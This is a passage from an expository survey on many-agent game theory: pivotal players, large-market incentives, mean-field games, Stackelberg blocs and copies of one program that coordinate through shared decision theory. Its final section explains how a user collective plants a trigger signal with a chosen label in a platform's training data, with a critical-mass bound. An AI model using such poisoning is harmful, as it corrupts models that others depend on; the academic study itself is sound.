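The market results suggest the more general question of how many players can influence a collective outcome. In *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000) call a player α-pivotal if its action changes the probability of the outcome by at least α, and they bound the number of such players when actions are noisy and independent.

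A simple version of the bound takes a few lines. Let each of N players independently play 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let any rule whatever turn the actions into a yes or a no. Call v_i the difference that player i's action makes to the probability of a yes. Because the players act independently, each accounts for a separate part of the outcome's variance, and player i's part is v_i²/4. These parts can't add up to more than the whole variance, which is at most 1/4. Hence

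v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N² ≤ 1

At most 100 players can therefore each change the probability by 0.1 or more, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. Average influence is at most 1/√N. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's sharper result shows that influence is greatest under simple majority rule, and with fair coin-flips it lowers the limit from 100 players to about 63.

This bound is more general than the derivation for averages because it holds however unequally the rule distributes influence. A rule that lets one chairperson decide gives that person an influence of 1 and everybody else none. But no rule within the bound can give substantial influence to a large share of the population. The bound depends on the noise. If each action has at least a 5 per cent chance of going either way, instead of 50, the same argument allows up to 526 players to reach an influence of 0.1. Without noise, it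 allows any number. For example, when a decision requires unanimity and everybody is certain to agree, each player can block it. The section "Norms, monitoring and targeted punishment" covers the implications for repeated games.

Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, showed that the equilibria of large simultaneous-move games remain approximate equilibria even if some players move early, hear what others did, or change their minds, as can happen in real populations. The result requires that players' types be independent, that payoffs vary continuously with the distribution of others' actions, and that nobody care which individual did what, though players can belong to a limited number of groups.

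In one of Kalai's examples, each player chooses between two computers. Each is equally likely to prefer either one, and receives 0.1 for choosing its favourite plus 0.9 times the share of others who make the same choice. If the players choose simultaneously, it is an equilibrium for all of them to choose their favourites. A player would regret choosing its favourite only if fewer than four ninths of the others had chosen the same computer. With ten others this happens 38 per cent of the time, with a hundred 14 per cent, and with a thousand about 0.02 per cent. When regret is this rare, a player gains almost nothing by learning the others' choices early. By Kalai's theorem, the probability that any player would regret its choice by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of players.

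A player still does well to follow the old equilibrium as long as the others do, but new equilibria can appear. If the players choose one after another, they might all copy the first, who would then determine what the whole population does. In a large population, a player can safely ignore others who choose independently, but the population's size doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Where large numbers do not help

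In some mechanisms, one participant can change the outcome sharply however large the market is. Azevedo and Budish describe a uniform-price auction with a supply of two objects per bidder, in which one bidder knows that all the others will ask for two objects at $100 each. If this bidder also asks for two, demand exactly equals supply. Asking for one instead creates a surplus and drops the price from $100 to zero, even with a million competitors. Uncertainty about the others' bids removes this power only if it affects the part of demand that sets the price. If the others each bid for two objects at $100 or $200 with equal probability, demand at $100 is still exactly two per bidder, so asking for one still drops the price to zero. If they instead want four objects each, at either $100 or $25, the number of high bidders varies, and the chance that one bidder determines the price becomes negligible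 as the market grows.

Cole and Tao describe a "bullying" equilibrium that also survives replication. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a bidder with a low value bids more than its rival's value, and the rival bids zero. With n items, n bullies and n rivals, the price is zero, but a rival that wants an item must outbid a bully and so pay more than the item is worth to it. This equilibrium requires exactly as many items as bullies. If the supply sometimes falls below n, the bullies pay each other's inflated bids, and if it sometimes exceeds n, a rival with a modest bid gets a spare item at a price near zero. Cole and Tao show that when the number of copies of each good is uncertain enough, and under further conditions on what bidders want, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as the auction grows, which means that strategic behaviour causes almost no loss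 of total welfare.

A trader can also keep gaining from manipulation when only one side of the market grows. In the wine and cloth example, a single wine owner facing any number of cloth owners can offer a tiny amount of wine and still receive all the cloth for sale, which makes it up to 41 per cent better off than honesty would. This maximum gain is the same with ten cloth owners or ten million, even though the cloth owners lose their influence as their numbers grow.

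In a newer example, Highsmith (2026), in *Do Preferences Matter in Balanced Task Allocation?*, designs a mechanism for assigning workplace tasks such as child-welfare cases or customer calls. Each worker must receive the same expected workload, and the mechanism takes preferences into account within that limit. Workers use budgets of artificial money to buy chances of receiving tasks, and the mechanism adjusts each budget until the workloads balance.

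Highsmith shows that this mechanism remains manipulable when only the number of workers grows. With two equally common and equally demanding types of task, x and y, the mechanism ranks workers by how much they claim to value x relative to y, then gives x to the top half and y to the rest. If 70 of 100 workers prefer x, about 20 of them get y, and almost any of these can get x by exaggerating. With 1,000 workers, about 200 are in this position, and each gains as much as before. Prices may well be stable in such a market, but one worker's report can change its own budget abruptly. In Azevedo and Budish's terms, the lie helps because of envy, since a worker who wanted x and got y prefers what others received.

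Adding more tasks while keeping the same workers doesn't help either. The problem goes away if the number of task types grows with the number of workers and all tasks carry equal weight. Nearly all workers then get their workload from their few favourite types, so they have little to gain by lying. Highsmith also argues that manipulation may do limited harm to productivity, because workers have reason to exaggerate their preferences but not to reverse them. He can show this only for a simplified case with two task types.

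### Honesty for everyone at once

Large-market guarantees may be weaker than they seem, even where they hold. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, object that these guarantees limit the incentive to lie "agent by agent" and then rely on every agent being content with an approximately optimal strategy. They don't ensure that honesty is exactly optimal for any positive fraction of agents, and a mechanism's outcome may change a great deal if even a small fraction misreports.

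If each of n agents has a 1/√n chance of being able to profit from a lie, each agent's chance vanishes as n grows, but the expected number of such agents is √n, or 100 in a population of 10,000. These opportunities may also arise together, as in the auction where demand exactly equals supply and every bidder can bring down the price. Kalai's exponential rate does cover all players at once, but it applies only to approximate optimality for players who follow an equilibrium.

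Nguyen and colleagues propose a stronger property, uniform strategyproofness. It requires that, whatever the agents' preferences, there is a probability of at least 1 − ε over the mechanism's random draws that no agent could get a better lottery by misreporting. The number of agents needed depends on ε but not on their preferences.

The mechanism limits manipulation by rounding. It counts how many agents report each type, rounds each count up to the next point on a grid with a random starting position, and computes prices from the rounded counts. Each agent then receives what is best for them at those prices, given a budget of artificial money drawn from the same distribution for everyone. A lie can help only if it changes the rounded counts. It lowers one type's count by one and raises another's by one, and either change matters only if the count is right next to a grid point. If the grid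 points are λ apart, the chance of this is 2/λ for any given type. With τ types, the chance that anybody can affect the prices is therefore at most 2τ/λ. This bound doesn't depend on the number of agents, because if one agent of a type can affect the prices, so can every other agent of that type.

With ten types and a grid step of 1,000, this bound is 2 per cent. The rounding adds fewer than 10,000 imaginary agents, which distorts a population of a million by under 1 per cent. A wider grid improves incentives but makes the picture of demand less accurate, so the mechanism is fully efficient only in the limit. Even five goods can be ranked in 120 ways, and with 120 types, meeting the same two targets would require a population of about 144 million. Nguyen and colleagues have shown that honesty for everyone at once is possible in principle, but this calculation gives little reason to expect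 it in markets of ordinary size.

### Agents that learn over time

These theorems all concern a single round. They carry over to learning agents to the extent that an agent cares only about the current round. Strategy-proofness in the large covers every full-support distribution of independent reports, so it doesn't matter whether the other agents arrived at their reports by calculation, habit or reinforcement learning. If there are many such agents, an agent loses almost nothing in the current round by reporting honestly.

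However, an agent that wants to shape the others would accept a loss today to change what they do tomorrow. The bound on immediate gains does not cover this, and a tiny gain per round could add up if it lasted. Whether it could last depends on what the others learn from. If they see only an aggregate that responds smoothly, the earlier derivation applies and one agent's influence is of order 1/N. In a uniform-price auction with whole-dollar bids, one report usually leaves the price unchanged, so the others learn nothing from it. Occasionally it changes the price, and then everyone learns from the change.

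Kalai's result comes closer to learning, because his players can observe each other and revise their choices. But they receive their payoffs only once, at the end, so his theorem doesn't cover a population that receives payoffs every round and carries its experience into the next.

Cole and Tao's work has the closest link to learning. Their proof that large auctions are nearly efficient also applies to the outcomes of no-regret learning, so bidders need not start at an equilibrium. A similar result holds for markets with reserve prices in which buyers have fixed budgets to spend. These results concern total welfare and leave open whether one bidder could profit by influencing how the no-regret learners adjust. They also do not extend to large populations in general, since no-regret learners in the effort game end at zero effort.

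Learning can also undermine the assumption that agents' reports are independent. Agents that adjust to the same published price tend to move together, and a population that settles into a routine loses some of the randomness that keeps agents from knowing exactly when a single report would tip the outcome. If all the bidders learn to ask for two objects at $100, one of them can again bring the price down to zero, as in the earlier auction.

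## Agents that anticipate the crowd without moving it

An infinitesimal agent has no influence, but it can still profit from a good forecast, like a bidder in a pay-as-bid auction who knows roughly what the price will be. In the effort game, an agent that expects average effort m̂ chooses 0.4m̂. If the average turns out to be m, the agent loses 0.08(m − m̂)² compared with the best it could have done. If everybody starts at full effort and then responds to the previous round's average, the average goes from 1 to 0.4 to 0.16. A single agent that foresees each drop gains 0.0288 in the next round and about 0.034 over all later rounds. A naive agent earns about 0.114 over the same rounds, so foresight adds 30 per cent, whether there are a thousand agents or a billion.

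Forecasts are less useful when the crowd changes slowly. If the others take small gradient steps with δ = 0.1, average effort falls by 6 per cent per round. The last observed average is then almost as good as a forecast, and foresight gains about 0.0025 in total. Foresight matters more for an agent that has to commit in advance. Over ten rounds the average falls from 1 to 0.54. An agent that fixed its effort at the start without expecting this fall would lose 0.017 in the tenth round, compared with 0.0003 for an agent that looks only one round ahead.

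### Policies for an unfamiliar crowd

An ordinary mean-field policy relies on the forecast built into the equilibrium, so it works only as long as the crowd follows the expected path. It fails if the population starts from a different distribution. It also fails after a common shock, such as a closed road or a storm, because a shock that affects everybody at once doesn't average out the way independent accidents do in a large population.

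Perrin, Laurière and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies*, give the example of agents that want to spread out evenly along a corridor. An agent in the middle should go right if most of the others start on the left, and left if they start on the right. A policy fitted to only one of these cases sends the agent into the crowd in the other. The researchers warn that an evacuation plan with this weakness could cause dangerous congestion.

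A population-conditioned policy avoids the problem by choosing the agent's action based on both its own state x and the current mean field μ. Perrin and colleagues call such a policy a master policy if it produces an equilibrium from every starting distribution. To construct one, they find the equilibrium that starts from each μ and keep only its first move. After everyone makes that move, the population has a new distribution, and the policy supplies the first move of the equilibrium that starts there.

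This provably works if there is exactly one equilibrium path from every starting point. The rest of an equilibrium path is also an equilibrium path from the population's current state, so successive first moves all belong to the same path. If there were several equilibria, successive first moves could belong to different ones, and the result might not be an equilibrium.

After a common shock, the agent sees the new distribution and responds to it. That is enough if the shock has only changed the distribution. If it also changes what happens next, as a closed road does, the agent needs to know about the shock itself.

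### The master equation

Lasry and Lions introduced the master equation, whose solution U(t, x, m) is the expected remaining cost for a cost-minimising player at position x at time t, when the population has distribution m and everybody plays the equilibrium from then on. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015) proved in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* that a solution exists under fairly general conditions.

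Each player chooses a velocity α at a cost L(x, α) and also drifts at random. In one dimension and without common shocks, the equation is

−∂_tU = F(x, m) + ∂_xxU − H(x, ∂_xU) + ∫ ∂_y D_mU dm(y) − ∫ D_mU · H_p(y, ∂_xU(t, y, m)) dm(y)

with U(T, x, m) = G(x, m) at the final time T. The left side is the rate at which the expected remaining cost falls as time passes, with x and m held fixed. The terms on the right account for it as follows:

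- F(x, m) is the cost of being at x in the crowd m, for example the discomfort of a packed beach.
- ∂_xxU is the effect of the player's own random drift.
- −H(x, ∂_xU) is the effect of the player's own steering. It equals the smallest value of L(x, α) + α·∂_xU that any velocity can achieve, which is the cost of moving plus the resulting change in U.
- The first integral is the effect of everybody else's random drift, which spreads the crowd out.
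- The second integral is the effect of everybody else's steering. H_p is the slope of H in its second argument, and a player at y moves with velocity −H_p(y, ∂_xU(t, y, m)), so the equation uses U to predict the others' movements as well.

D_mU is the derivative with respect to the distribution, and it takes two steps to define. The first step is to move a small share s of the population from its present distribution m towards another distribution m′. The resulting change in U, divided by s, tends to

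∫ (δU/δm)(m, y) d(m′ − m)(y)

as s goes to zero. The function δU/δm thus gives the effect of putting slightly more of the population at y. D_mU(t, x, m, y) is the slope of this function in y, so it gives the effect on a player at x when the agents at y shift a little.

Suppose a player at position x has cost U = (x − m̄)²/2, where m̄ is the crowd's average position. Then D_mU = m̄ − x, which is 2 for a player two units to the left of the average. If all the others move one small step to the right, this player's cost rises by 2 times the step. If only one of 100 others moves, it rises by 0.02 times the step.

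The same scaling holds in general. Let v_i be player i's expected remaining cost in the game with N players. Cardaliaguet and colleagues show informally that

∂v_i/∂x_j ≈ D_mU(t, x_i, m, x_j)/(N − 1)

which means that one opponent's effect on a player's cost shrinks as 1/N, like the stake in LOLA's shaping term. D_mU itself does not shrink. The master equation therefore contains the value of moving the crowd, even though no infinitesimal player can move it, and a large player can use the same derivative.

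Cardaliaguet and colleagues also prove that, averaged over the players, the gap between v_i and U is at most a constant divided by N. They call the simplicity of the limit surprising, because each player in the finite game sees every other player's position and can react to it, whereas in the limit it only needs to see the distribution. The players in this theorem react only to current positions, so the result doesn't rule out norms that punish a player for past conduct. The guarantee for the players' actual paths is much weaker. In one dimension, the bound on the error falls as N to the power −1/9, so halving the bound takes 512 times as many players, though actual convergence may be faster.

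Common shocks move the player and the crowd at the same time and make the future distribution random, so they add terms to the equation, including second derivatives with respect to m. The mean field no longer follows a fixed path, but U still gives the expected cost for whichever distribution the shocks produce.

To prove that a unique smooth solution exists, Cardaliaguet and colleagues assume that the costs vary smoothly with position and distribution, that H is smooth and suitably curved, and that space wraps around like a circle, which spares them the treatment of boundaries. The most restrictive assumption is crowd aversion, in the form of the Lasry–Lions condition. In terms of costs, it requires

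∫ (F(x, m) − F(x, m′)) d(m − m′)(x) ≥ 0

for any two distributions m and m′, and the same for G. The condition is unnecessary if the time horizon is short enough, because expectations about the others then have little time to reinforce themselves.

### Learning to respond to any crowd

Solving the master equation directly is rarely practical because one of its inputs is a whole distribution. Perrin and colleagues instead trained a neural network that receives an agent's position and a histogram of the population. Their method, Master Fictitious Play, is fictitious play with a separate running average of the mean field for each of several starting distributions.

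The experiments used a corridor of 32 cells, where agents try to spread out, and a beach of 16 by 16 cells, where agents want to be near a bar but away from the crowd. The training crowds were bell-shaped, with four different centres in the corridor. The test crowds included bell shapes with new centres and widths, and irregular crowds made by drawing a random number for each cell.

The main measure was exploitability, the most that one agent could gain by switching to another policy while everybody else keeps the tested one. It is zero at an equilibrium. On the beach, the master policy did better than policies specialised for other starts and one trained on rewards averaged over all the training starts. It also beat a network trained the same way as the master policy but without the histogram. That comparison is the most informative, because only the information about the crowd differed.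 The irregular crowds in the corridor were a weak test, since even moving at random worked well on them.

*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Laurière and colleagues, 2024) replaces fictitious play with mirror descent. Adding up the Q-functions of many past neural networks would be slow, so the method trains a single network to represent their sum. The logarithm of the previous policy, multiplied by a constant, equals the sum of the earlier Q-functions up to a term that doesn't affect the choice of action. Adding this scaled logarithm to the newest Q-function gives the new sum. In each iteration, the network also trains on a mixture of experience from all the starting distributions. With too little stored experience, it lost its ability to handle some of them.

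The table gives exploitability on test distributions after 200 training iterations, where lower is better. "Blind" policies do not see the mean field. The scores depend on each game's rewards, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Fictitious play, blind | Fictitious play, conditioned | Mirror descent, blind | Mirror descent, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out in one room | 135.32 | 84.76 | 163.42 | 78.2 |
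| Spreading out in four rooms | 146.45 | 72.66 | 159.67 | 60.0 |
| Beach bar | 83.24 | 40.12 | 61.71 | 22.05 |
| Staying near the average position | 0 | 22.78 | 0 | 8.20 |

With mirror descent, seeing the crowd reduced exploitability by 52 to 64 per cent in the first three games. Exploitability remained well above zero, so these policies only roughly approximate a master policy.

In the fourth game, only the blind policies were perfect, not the conditioned ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving was so small that the blind policies could send every agent to the same spot from any start. An agent that knows the meeting place doesn't need to watch the crowd, and the extra input only makes its policy harder to learn.

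In the newest version, *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*, Wu, Lauriere and colleagues (2025) handle common shocks by giving the network the whole history of shocks as well as the current distribution. They report better convergence than the fictitious-play method across seven standard games. Their convergence argument again relies on the Lasry–Lions condition, applied separately for each shock.

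### Forecasting a population that is still learning

A master policy responds to the current crowd on the assumption that everyone will play the equilibrium from now on. A population that is still learning does not play the equilibrium, and its current behaviour may not reveal how it will change. To predict that change, an agent also needs to know what the others have learned so far.

Hu, Leung and Leung (2019), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games*, model this for a very large population of Q-learners. In each round, every agent picks an action and plays it against a number of randomly chosen opponents. For each action j it keeps a value Q_j, an estimate of the payoff, and it moves the value of the action it has just used towards the payoff it received. It chooses action j with probability

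x_j(Q) = exp(τQ_j) / Σ_k exp(τQ_k)

where a higher τ means less experimentation.

If an agent meets enough opponents, its average payoff is close to what it would earn against the population's mean policy x̄. Let r_j(x̄) be the expected payoff of action j against that policy, and η the learning rate. On average, the agent's value for action j then changes at the rate

v_j(Q, x̄) = η · x_j(Q) · (r_j(x̄) − Q_j)

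The factor x_j(Q) appears because an agent learns about an action only when it uses it.

Hu and colleagues then treat each agent as a point in a space with one axis for each action's value. Let p(Q, t) be the density of agents at Q. The number of agents in any small region changes only as agents enter or leave it, which gives the Fokker–Planck equation

∂p/∂t = −∇·(p v)

This equation often has another term for random spreading, but the model follows only the expected change in each agent's values, so that term is absent. The mean policy is the average of x(Q) over the density:

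x̄ = ∫ x(Q) p(Q, t) dQ

These three equations describe the whole population. The density determines the mean policy, which determines how fast the values change and therefore the next density. The state of the population is a distribution over learned values, and the population's current behaviour is only a summary of that state.

A forecaster who sees only the share of agents choosing each action cannot distinguish between populations that have the same shares but will change at very different rates. In the stag hunt that Hu and colleagues use, a hare hunter receives 1 against another hare hunter and 2 against a stag hunter, while a stag hunter receives 0 against a hare hunter and 4 against another stag hunter. Suppose half of all choices are "stag" in each of two made-up populations. In the undecided population, every agent values both actions at 1.5. In the divided population, half of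 the agents value stag at 3 and hare at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. At η = 0.1 and τ = 2, the share of stag choices initially rises by about 1.25 percentage points per round in the undecided population, and about a hundred times more slowly in the divided one.

Hu and colleagues compared their equations with simulations of 1,000 agents in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, running each setting 100 times. The predicted average values nearly matched the simulated ones, whether agents met 50 opponents per round or all 999. The equations also reproduced how the stag hunt developed differently from different initial values. This is good evidence for the approximation in games with two actions and no changing state, but all the agents used the same learning rule with the same settings.

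An infinitesimal learning-aware agent could run these equations forward to predict the others' behaviour and prepare for it. It would have to know their learning rule and infer their hidden values, perhaps from how quickly their behaviour changes. Its own values have no weight in p, so acting on the forecast would not make it wrong. But the equations describe naive learners, which Hu and colleagues call "usually myopic" because each adjusts to a mean policy that their joint learning is about to change. If a noticeable share of the population started to forecast, the forecast would become wrong.

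### When everyone anticipates

In the effort game, suppose all agents forecast one round ahead, each believing the others are naive. Starting from full effort, they all expect an average of 0.4 and choose 0.16, so all the forecasts are wrong. If they all allow for the others' forecasts as well, the average is 0.064. Zero is the only forecast that remains correct when everybody acts on it, and effort then stops at once.

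Naive agents earn about 0.114 each over the rounds after the start. Agents that all look one step ahead earn 0.035, and agents with fully consistent forecasts earn nothing. Foresight gives a lone forecaster an extra 0.034, but when everybody has it, each agent earns at least 0.079 less than if all were naive. Naive agents do better because they are slow to stop working, and everybody benefits from that work.

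Anticipation can do more good in games where naive learners overshoot, such as beachgoers who all rush to yesterday's empty beach. But forecasting only one step ahead may instead push attendance further from equilibrium. Suppose that when attendance is above equilibrium, naive agents respond by pushing it below equilibrium by 0.8 times as much. The deviation then shrinks by 20 per cent per round, or by 36 per cent if all agents forecast one another's naive response. If the factor is 1.2, the deviation grows by 20 per cent per round without forecasting and by 44 per cent with it.

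The master equation describes the case in which every agent's forecast takes the other agents' forecasts into account. No agent can gain by forecasting better, though one that stopped forecasting could lose. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018) explains that if the master equation is well-posed, meaning roughly that it has one well-behaved solution, then the game has only one equilibrium from any starting time and distribution. Games with several self-fulfilling forecasts therefore fall outside this theory. For example, agents that want to meet may accept any of several places as long as they all expect the same one. An infinitesimal agent gains from guessing the place correctly but cannot change where the others go.

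## Blocs of identical copies as large players

An infinitesimal agent can only forecast how the population will behave, but a large group of agents that share one policy can change that behavior. If a company runs 100,000 of a million agents on the same policy, changing that policy moves the mean field as much as one player's change does in a ten-player game. The bloc keeps this influence however large the population becomes, as long as its share stays the same.

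### Major players and leaders

Mean-field theory has two standard models of a player too large to ignore. In a major-minor game, one major player and a continuum of infinitesimal minor players all choose at the same time, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy first, and the followers then settle into an equilibrium among themselves. Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced this order of play in 1934 for markets that some firms dominate. A company that fixes a policy for months while everyone else adapts daily resembles a Stackelberg leader, whereas one that adapts as fast as the others is closer to a major player.

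A major player can't treat the mean field as fixed, because the mean field changes with the player's own choice. Laurière therefore holds the minor players' policy fixed and lets the mean field adjust. If ordinary drivers' policy is to avoid the motorway whenever a large fleet of lorries is on it, the fleet changes the traffic by setting out, even though nobody's policy has changed. A major player can therefore have influence without moving first, and how much it has depends on what the minor players can observe. Random shocks to the major player don't average out, so the mean field becomes random too.

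The leader in a Stackelberg game has to solve one problem inside another. Let λ be its policy, V₀ its payoff, and 𝒩(λ) the set of mean-field equilibria that the followers can reach under λ. The leader's problem is to

maximise V₀(λ, μ) over λ, where μ is the mean field of an equilibrium in 𝒩(λ)

If one policy can lead to several equilibria, the leader's choice of policy depends on which equilibrium it expects. An optimistic leader assumes the one it likes best, and a pessimistic leader assumes the one it likes least. *A Machine Learning Method for Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2023) avoids this ambiguity by allowing only policies that lead to exactly one equilibrium.

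Dayanıklı and Laurière also turn the two problems into one. In the equations for the followers' equilibrium, the distribution evolves forward from today, while the followers' valuations are worked out backward from the final date. The method has the leader also choose the initial valuations, runs everything forward, and adds a penalty to the leader's objective if the valuations miss their required final values. They prove that the solutions of this combined problem converge to those of the original one.

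*On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games* (Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the solution for infinitely many followers is nearly right when a leader has a large but finite number of them. No follower can gain much by deviating, whatever the leader's policy, and the leader can't gain much by choosing another policy. Followers in the model receive information after random delays, which complicates the proof and weakens the bounds. If a follower's state has fewer than four dimensions and the delay takes discrete values, the error falls at least as fast as N to the power −1/4, where N is the number of followers, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many followers. In a special case where the distribution enters the equations linearly, halving it takes four times as many.

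All of this theory assumes the followers are in equilibrium. Followers who are still learning need time to reach equilibrium, so the leader's problem describes what a patient bloc should do when the others' learning converges.

### The effort game with one bloc

The effort game has this property. Suppose a bloc with share β of the population chooses effort x for all its members, and the outsiders are infinitesimal naive learners who choose y. Average effort is m = βx + (1 − β)y.

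Consider a single step of learning first. Each outsider changes its effort by η(0.4m − y). The bloc's stake in the outsiders' effort is (1 − β)(0.4x + 0.2), because they supply a share 1 − β of the average, and its leverage over their step is 0.4β. Multiplying these by η gives the bloc's shaping term:

η · 0.4 · (0.4x + 0.2) · β(1 − β)

When β = 1/N, the factor β(1 − β) equals (N − 1)/N², the factor found earlier for N separate learners. At full effort and η = 0.1, a bloc of 100 million agents in a population of a billion therefore has a shaping term of 0.00216, the same as one of ten players. The term is largest for a bloc with half of the population. Beyond that, the bloc's leverage still grows, but the term shrinks because fewer outsiders are left to shape.

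In the long run the outsiders settle at y = 0.4m, and substituting this into the average gives

m = βx/(0.6 + 0.4β)

A bloc that anticipates the outsiders' learning maximises 0.4xm + 0.2m − x²/2 with this m, and the best choice is x = β/(3 − 2β). A bloc that takes the outsiders as fixed counts only its direct effect on the average, which is β per unit of effort. It stops adjusting when

0.4m + β(0.4x + 0.2) − x = 0

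and together with the same equation for m, this gives a lower effort. The payoffs in the table are for the bloc that anticipates.

| Bloc's share β | Effort, taking outsiders as fixed | Effort, anticipating their learning | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.0006 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.070 | 0.180 |
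| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | – |

A bloc that takes the outsiders as fixed corresponds to the major-minor game, and a bloc that anticipates their learning corresponds to the Stackelberg game. Anticipation raises the bloc's effort by 60 per cent at β = 0.1 and by 38 per cent at β = 0.5. The two efforts are equal at β = 1, where the bloc faces the planner's problem. For very small blocs, anticipation multiplies effort by about 1.67, but effort is only about β/3.

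The bloc has to forgo short-term gains to keep the outsiders' effort up. At β = 0.5, the outsiders settle at 0.0625. The bloc could then gain 0.0012 in one round by cutting its effort from 0.25 to about 0.19, but the outsiders would respond by lowering theirs. A bloc that ignores their learning keeps making such cuts until its effort reaches 0.18, where both its members and the outsiders are worse off.

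In *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025) study a similar mixture in a population whose state changes over time. Selfish agents play an equilibrium among themselves, while cooperative agents minimise the average cost of their own group. Each side takes the other's distribution as given, so the cooperators act as a bloc but don't anticipate how the selfish agents will respond. The paper applies the model to a fishery that selfish boats would overfish, since no single boat affects the stock.

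Dayanıklı and Laurière's cooperators know that part of the population is selfish. Those in an earlier model follow the plan that would be best if everybody cooperated. In the effort game, if half of the population cooperates and makes full effort without allowing for the outsiders' selfishness, each cooperator loses 0.125, each outsider gains 0.156, and the average payoff is 0.016. If the cooperators allow for this selfishness and choose an effort of 0.18, the average payoff is 0.019 and nobody loses.

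A bloc can also move the mean field without shaping the other agents' behavior. In routing games, which model traffic, a fleet under one control is an atomic player and independent drivers are nonatomic. Suppose that a wide road always takes 60 minutes, while a narrow one takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of all drivers who use it. Independent drivers all choose the narrow road, since it is never slower, and every trip takes 60 minutes. A fleet with half of the cars minimizes its average travel time by sending half of its own cars along the wide road. The narrow road then takes 45 minutes, and the fleet's average falls to 52.5 minutes. The independent drivers stay on the narrow road whatever the fleet does, so the fleet gains nothing from committing first or from anticipating their learning.

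### What turns many agents into a bloc

Agents that behave identically act as a large player only if whoever or whatever chooses their common policy takes account of the whole group's effect on the mean field. Identical behavior alone isn't enough, since identical naive learners in the effort game all make zero effort.

A common owner has a reason to do so, because it collects all the members' payoffs. Shared training updates are less reliable. Suppose one neural network controls every member, and training estimates how each could have raised its own payoff if the others' behaviour had stayed the same. Each member then contributes the slope 0.4m − x, and the shared update drives the whole group towards zero effort. If training instead changes the network and measures the effect on the group's average payoff, the slope gains the term β(0.4x + 0.2), and the group becomes a bloc.

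Independent agents can also agree on a common effort, but each would then do better by leaving. In the effort game, an outsider earns at least twice as much as a member of an anticipating bloc of any size. Even if everybody has joined, an agent that leaves raises its payoff from 0.1 to 0.28. Such an agreement therefore needs enforcement, whereas copies that an owner controls cannot leave.

### Copies that expect their choices to match

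Copies of one program might act as a bloc without an owner, communication or enforcement. Suppose each copy cares only about its own payoff, the copies make up share β of the population, and all of them know this and face the same decision. Decision theorists disagree about whether the copies should then act as a bloc.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. One copy's effort has no effect on the average, so the copy should choose 0.4m, and if all copies reason this way they end at zero. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes the action. A copy that chooses a higher effort should expect all the others to have chosen it too, so it expects the average to rise by β per unit and makes the same calculation as a bloc. Functional decision theory gives the same answer as evidential decision theory here, because it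 holds that a copy should choose as if it were setting the output of the program that all the copies run.

The case for acting as a bloc is that the copies' choices match. If the program is deterministic and the inputs are the same, one copy can't slack while the rest work, so that possibility shouldn't count in favour of slacking. Copies that accept this argument also do better. When the copies make up half of the population and outsiders' behaviour is taken as fixed, they earn about 0.014 each, while copies that follow the causal theory earn nothing.

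Causal theorists reply that a copy's choice is evidence about the other copies but doesn't influence them. Whatever the others have done, a copy that now makes an effort above 0.4m only lowers its own payoff. The same reasoning recommends defection in the mean-field prisoner's dilemma. Causal theorists can grant that copies that reason the other way get higher payoffs. On this view, those copies do better because of the kind of program they are, which doesn't show that any one of them chose well.

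The two sides agree about choices made before copying. An agent that can fix its policy before it is copied causes the behaviour of all its copies, so even under the causal theory it should choose the bloc's policy. The same holds for a developer that cares about the copies' total payoff. The disagreement therefore matters most for copies that have to settle the question themselves because their designers never did.

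The evidential argument also weakens quickly if the match is imperfect. Suppose a copy expects that when it changes its effort, the other copies will change theirs by only a fifth as much. It then treats a share of 0.5 as if it were 0.1, and the group's effort falls from 0.18 to about 0.028. Copies may behave differently because they see different inputs or make random choices, and two copies on opposite sides of a sale have opposed interests even if they reason identically. The section "Whether many AI agents are many independent players" covers how closely deployed AI copies match.

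The calculation doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. In another model from their work on common resources, Dayanıklı and Laurière let each agent's cost depend on the population's distribution with weight λ and on the distribution of the agent's own state with weight 1 − λ. They interpret 1 − λ as the agent's altruism. The same formula fits a selfish agent who believes that a share 1 − λ of the crowd will do whatever it does. The model is an ordinary mean-field game when λ = 1 and the planner's problem when λ = 0. If everyone in the effort game uses λ = 0.5, they all choose 0.25, the same effort as two naive players.

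### Collectives that change what a platform learns

Research on algorithmic collective action studies how large a group of users must be to change what a platform's model learns. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models a firm that trains on data from all its users, a share α of whom alter their data according to a common rule. The critical mass is the smallest α at which the group reaches a chosen success rate.

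Suppose that the collective wants the firm's model to give a certain label to anything that carries a particular signal, such as an unusual punctuation mark. Members put the mark in their own items and attach the label. Let ξ be the probability that an ordinary item carries the signal anyway, and Δ the largest lead that any rival label has among such items. If the firm's classifier is optimal for the data it receives, the success rate S satisfies

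S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ

The classifier chooses the most common label among items with the signal. The members' items have total weight α and must outweigh the ordinary items with the signal, which have weight (1 − α)ξ and among which a rival label leads by at most Δ. If one ordinary item in a thousand carries the signal and Δ is at its maximum of 1, a collective with 1 per cent of the users succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time.

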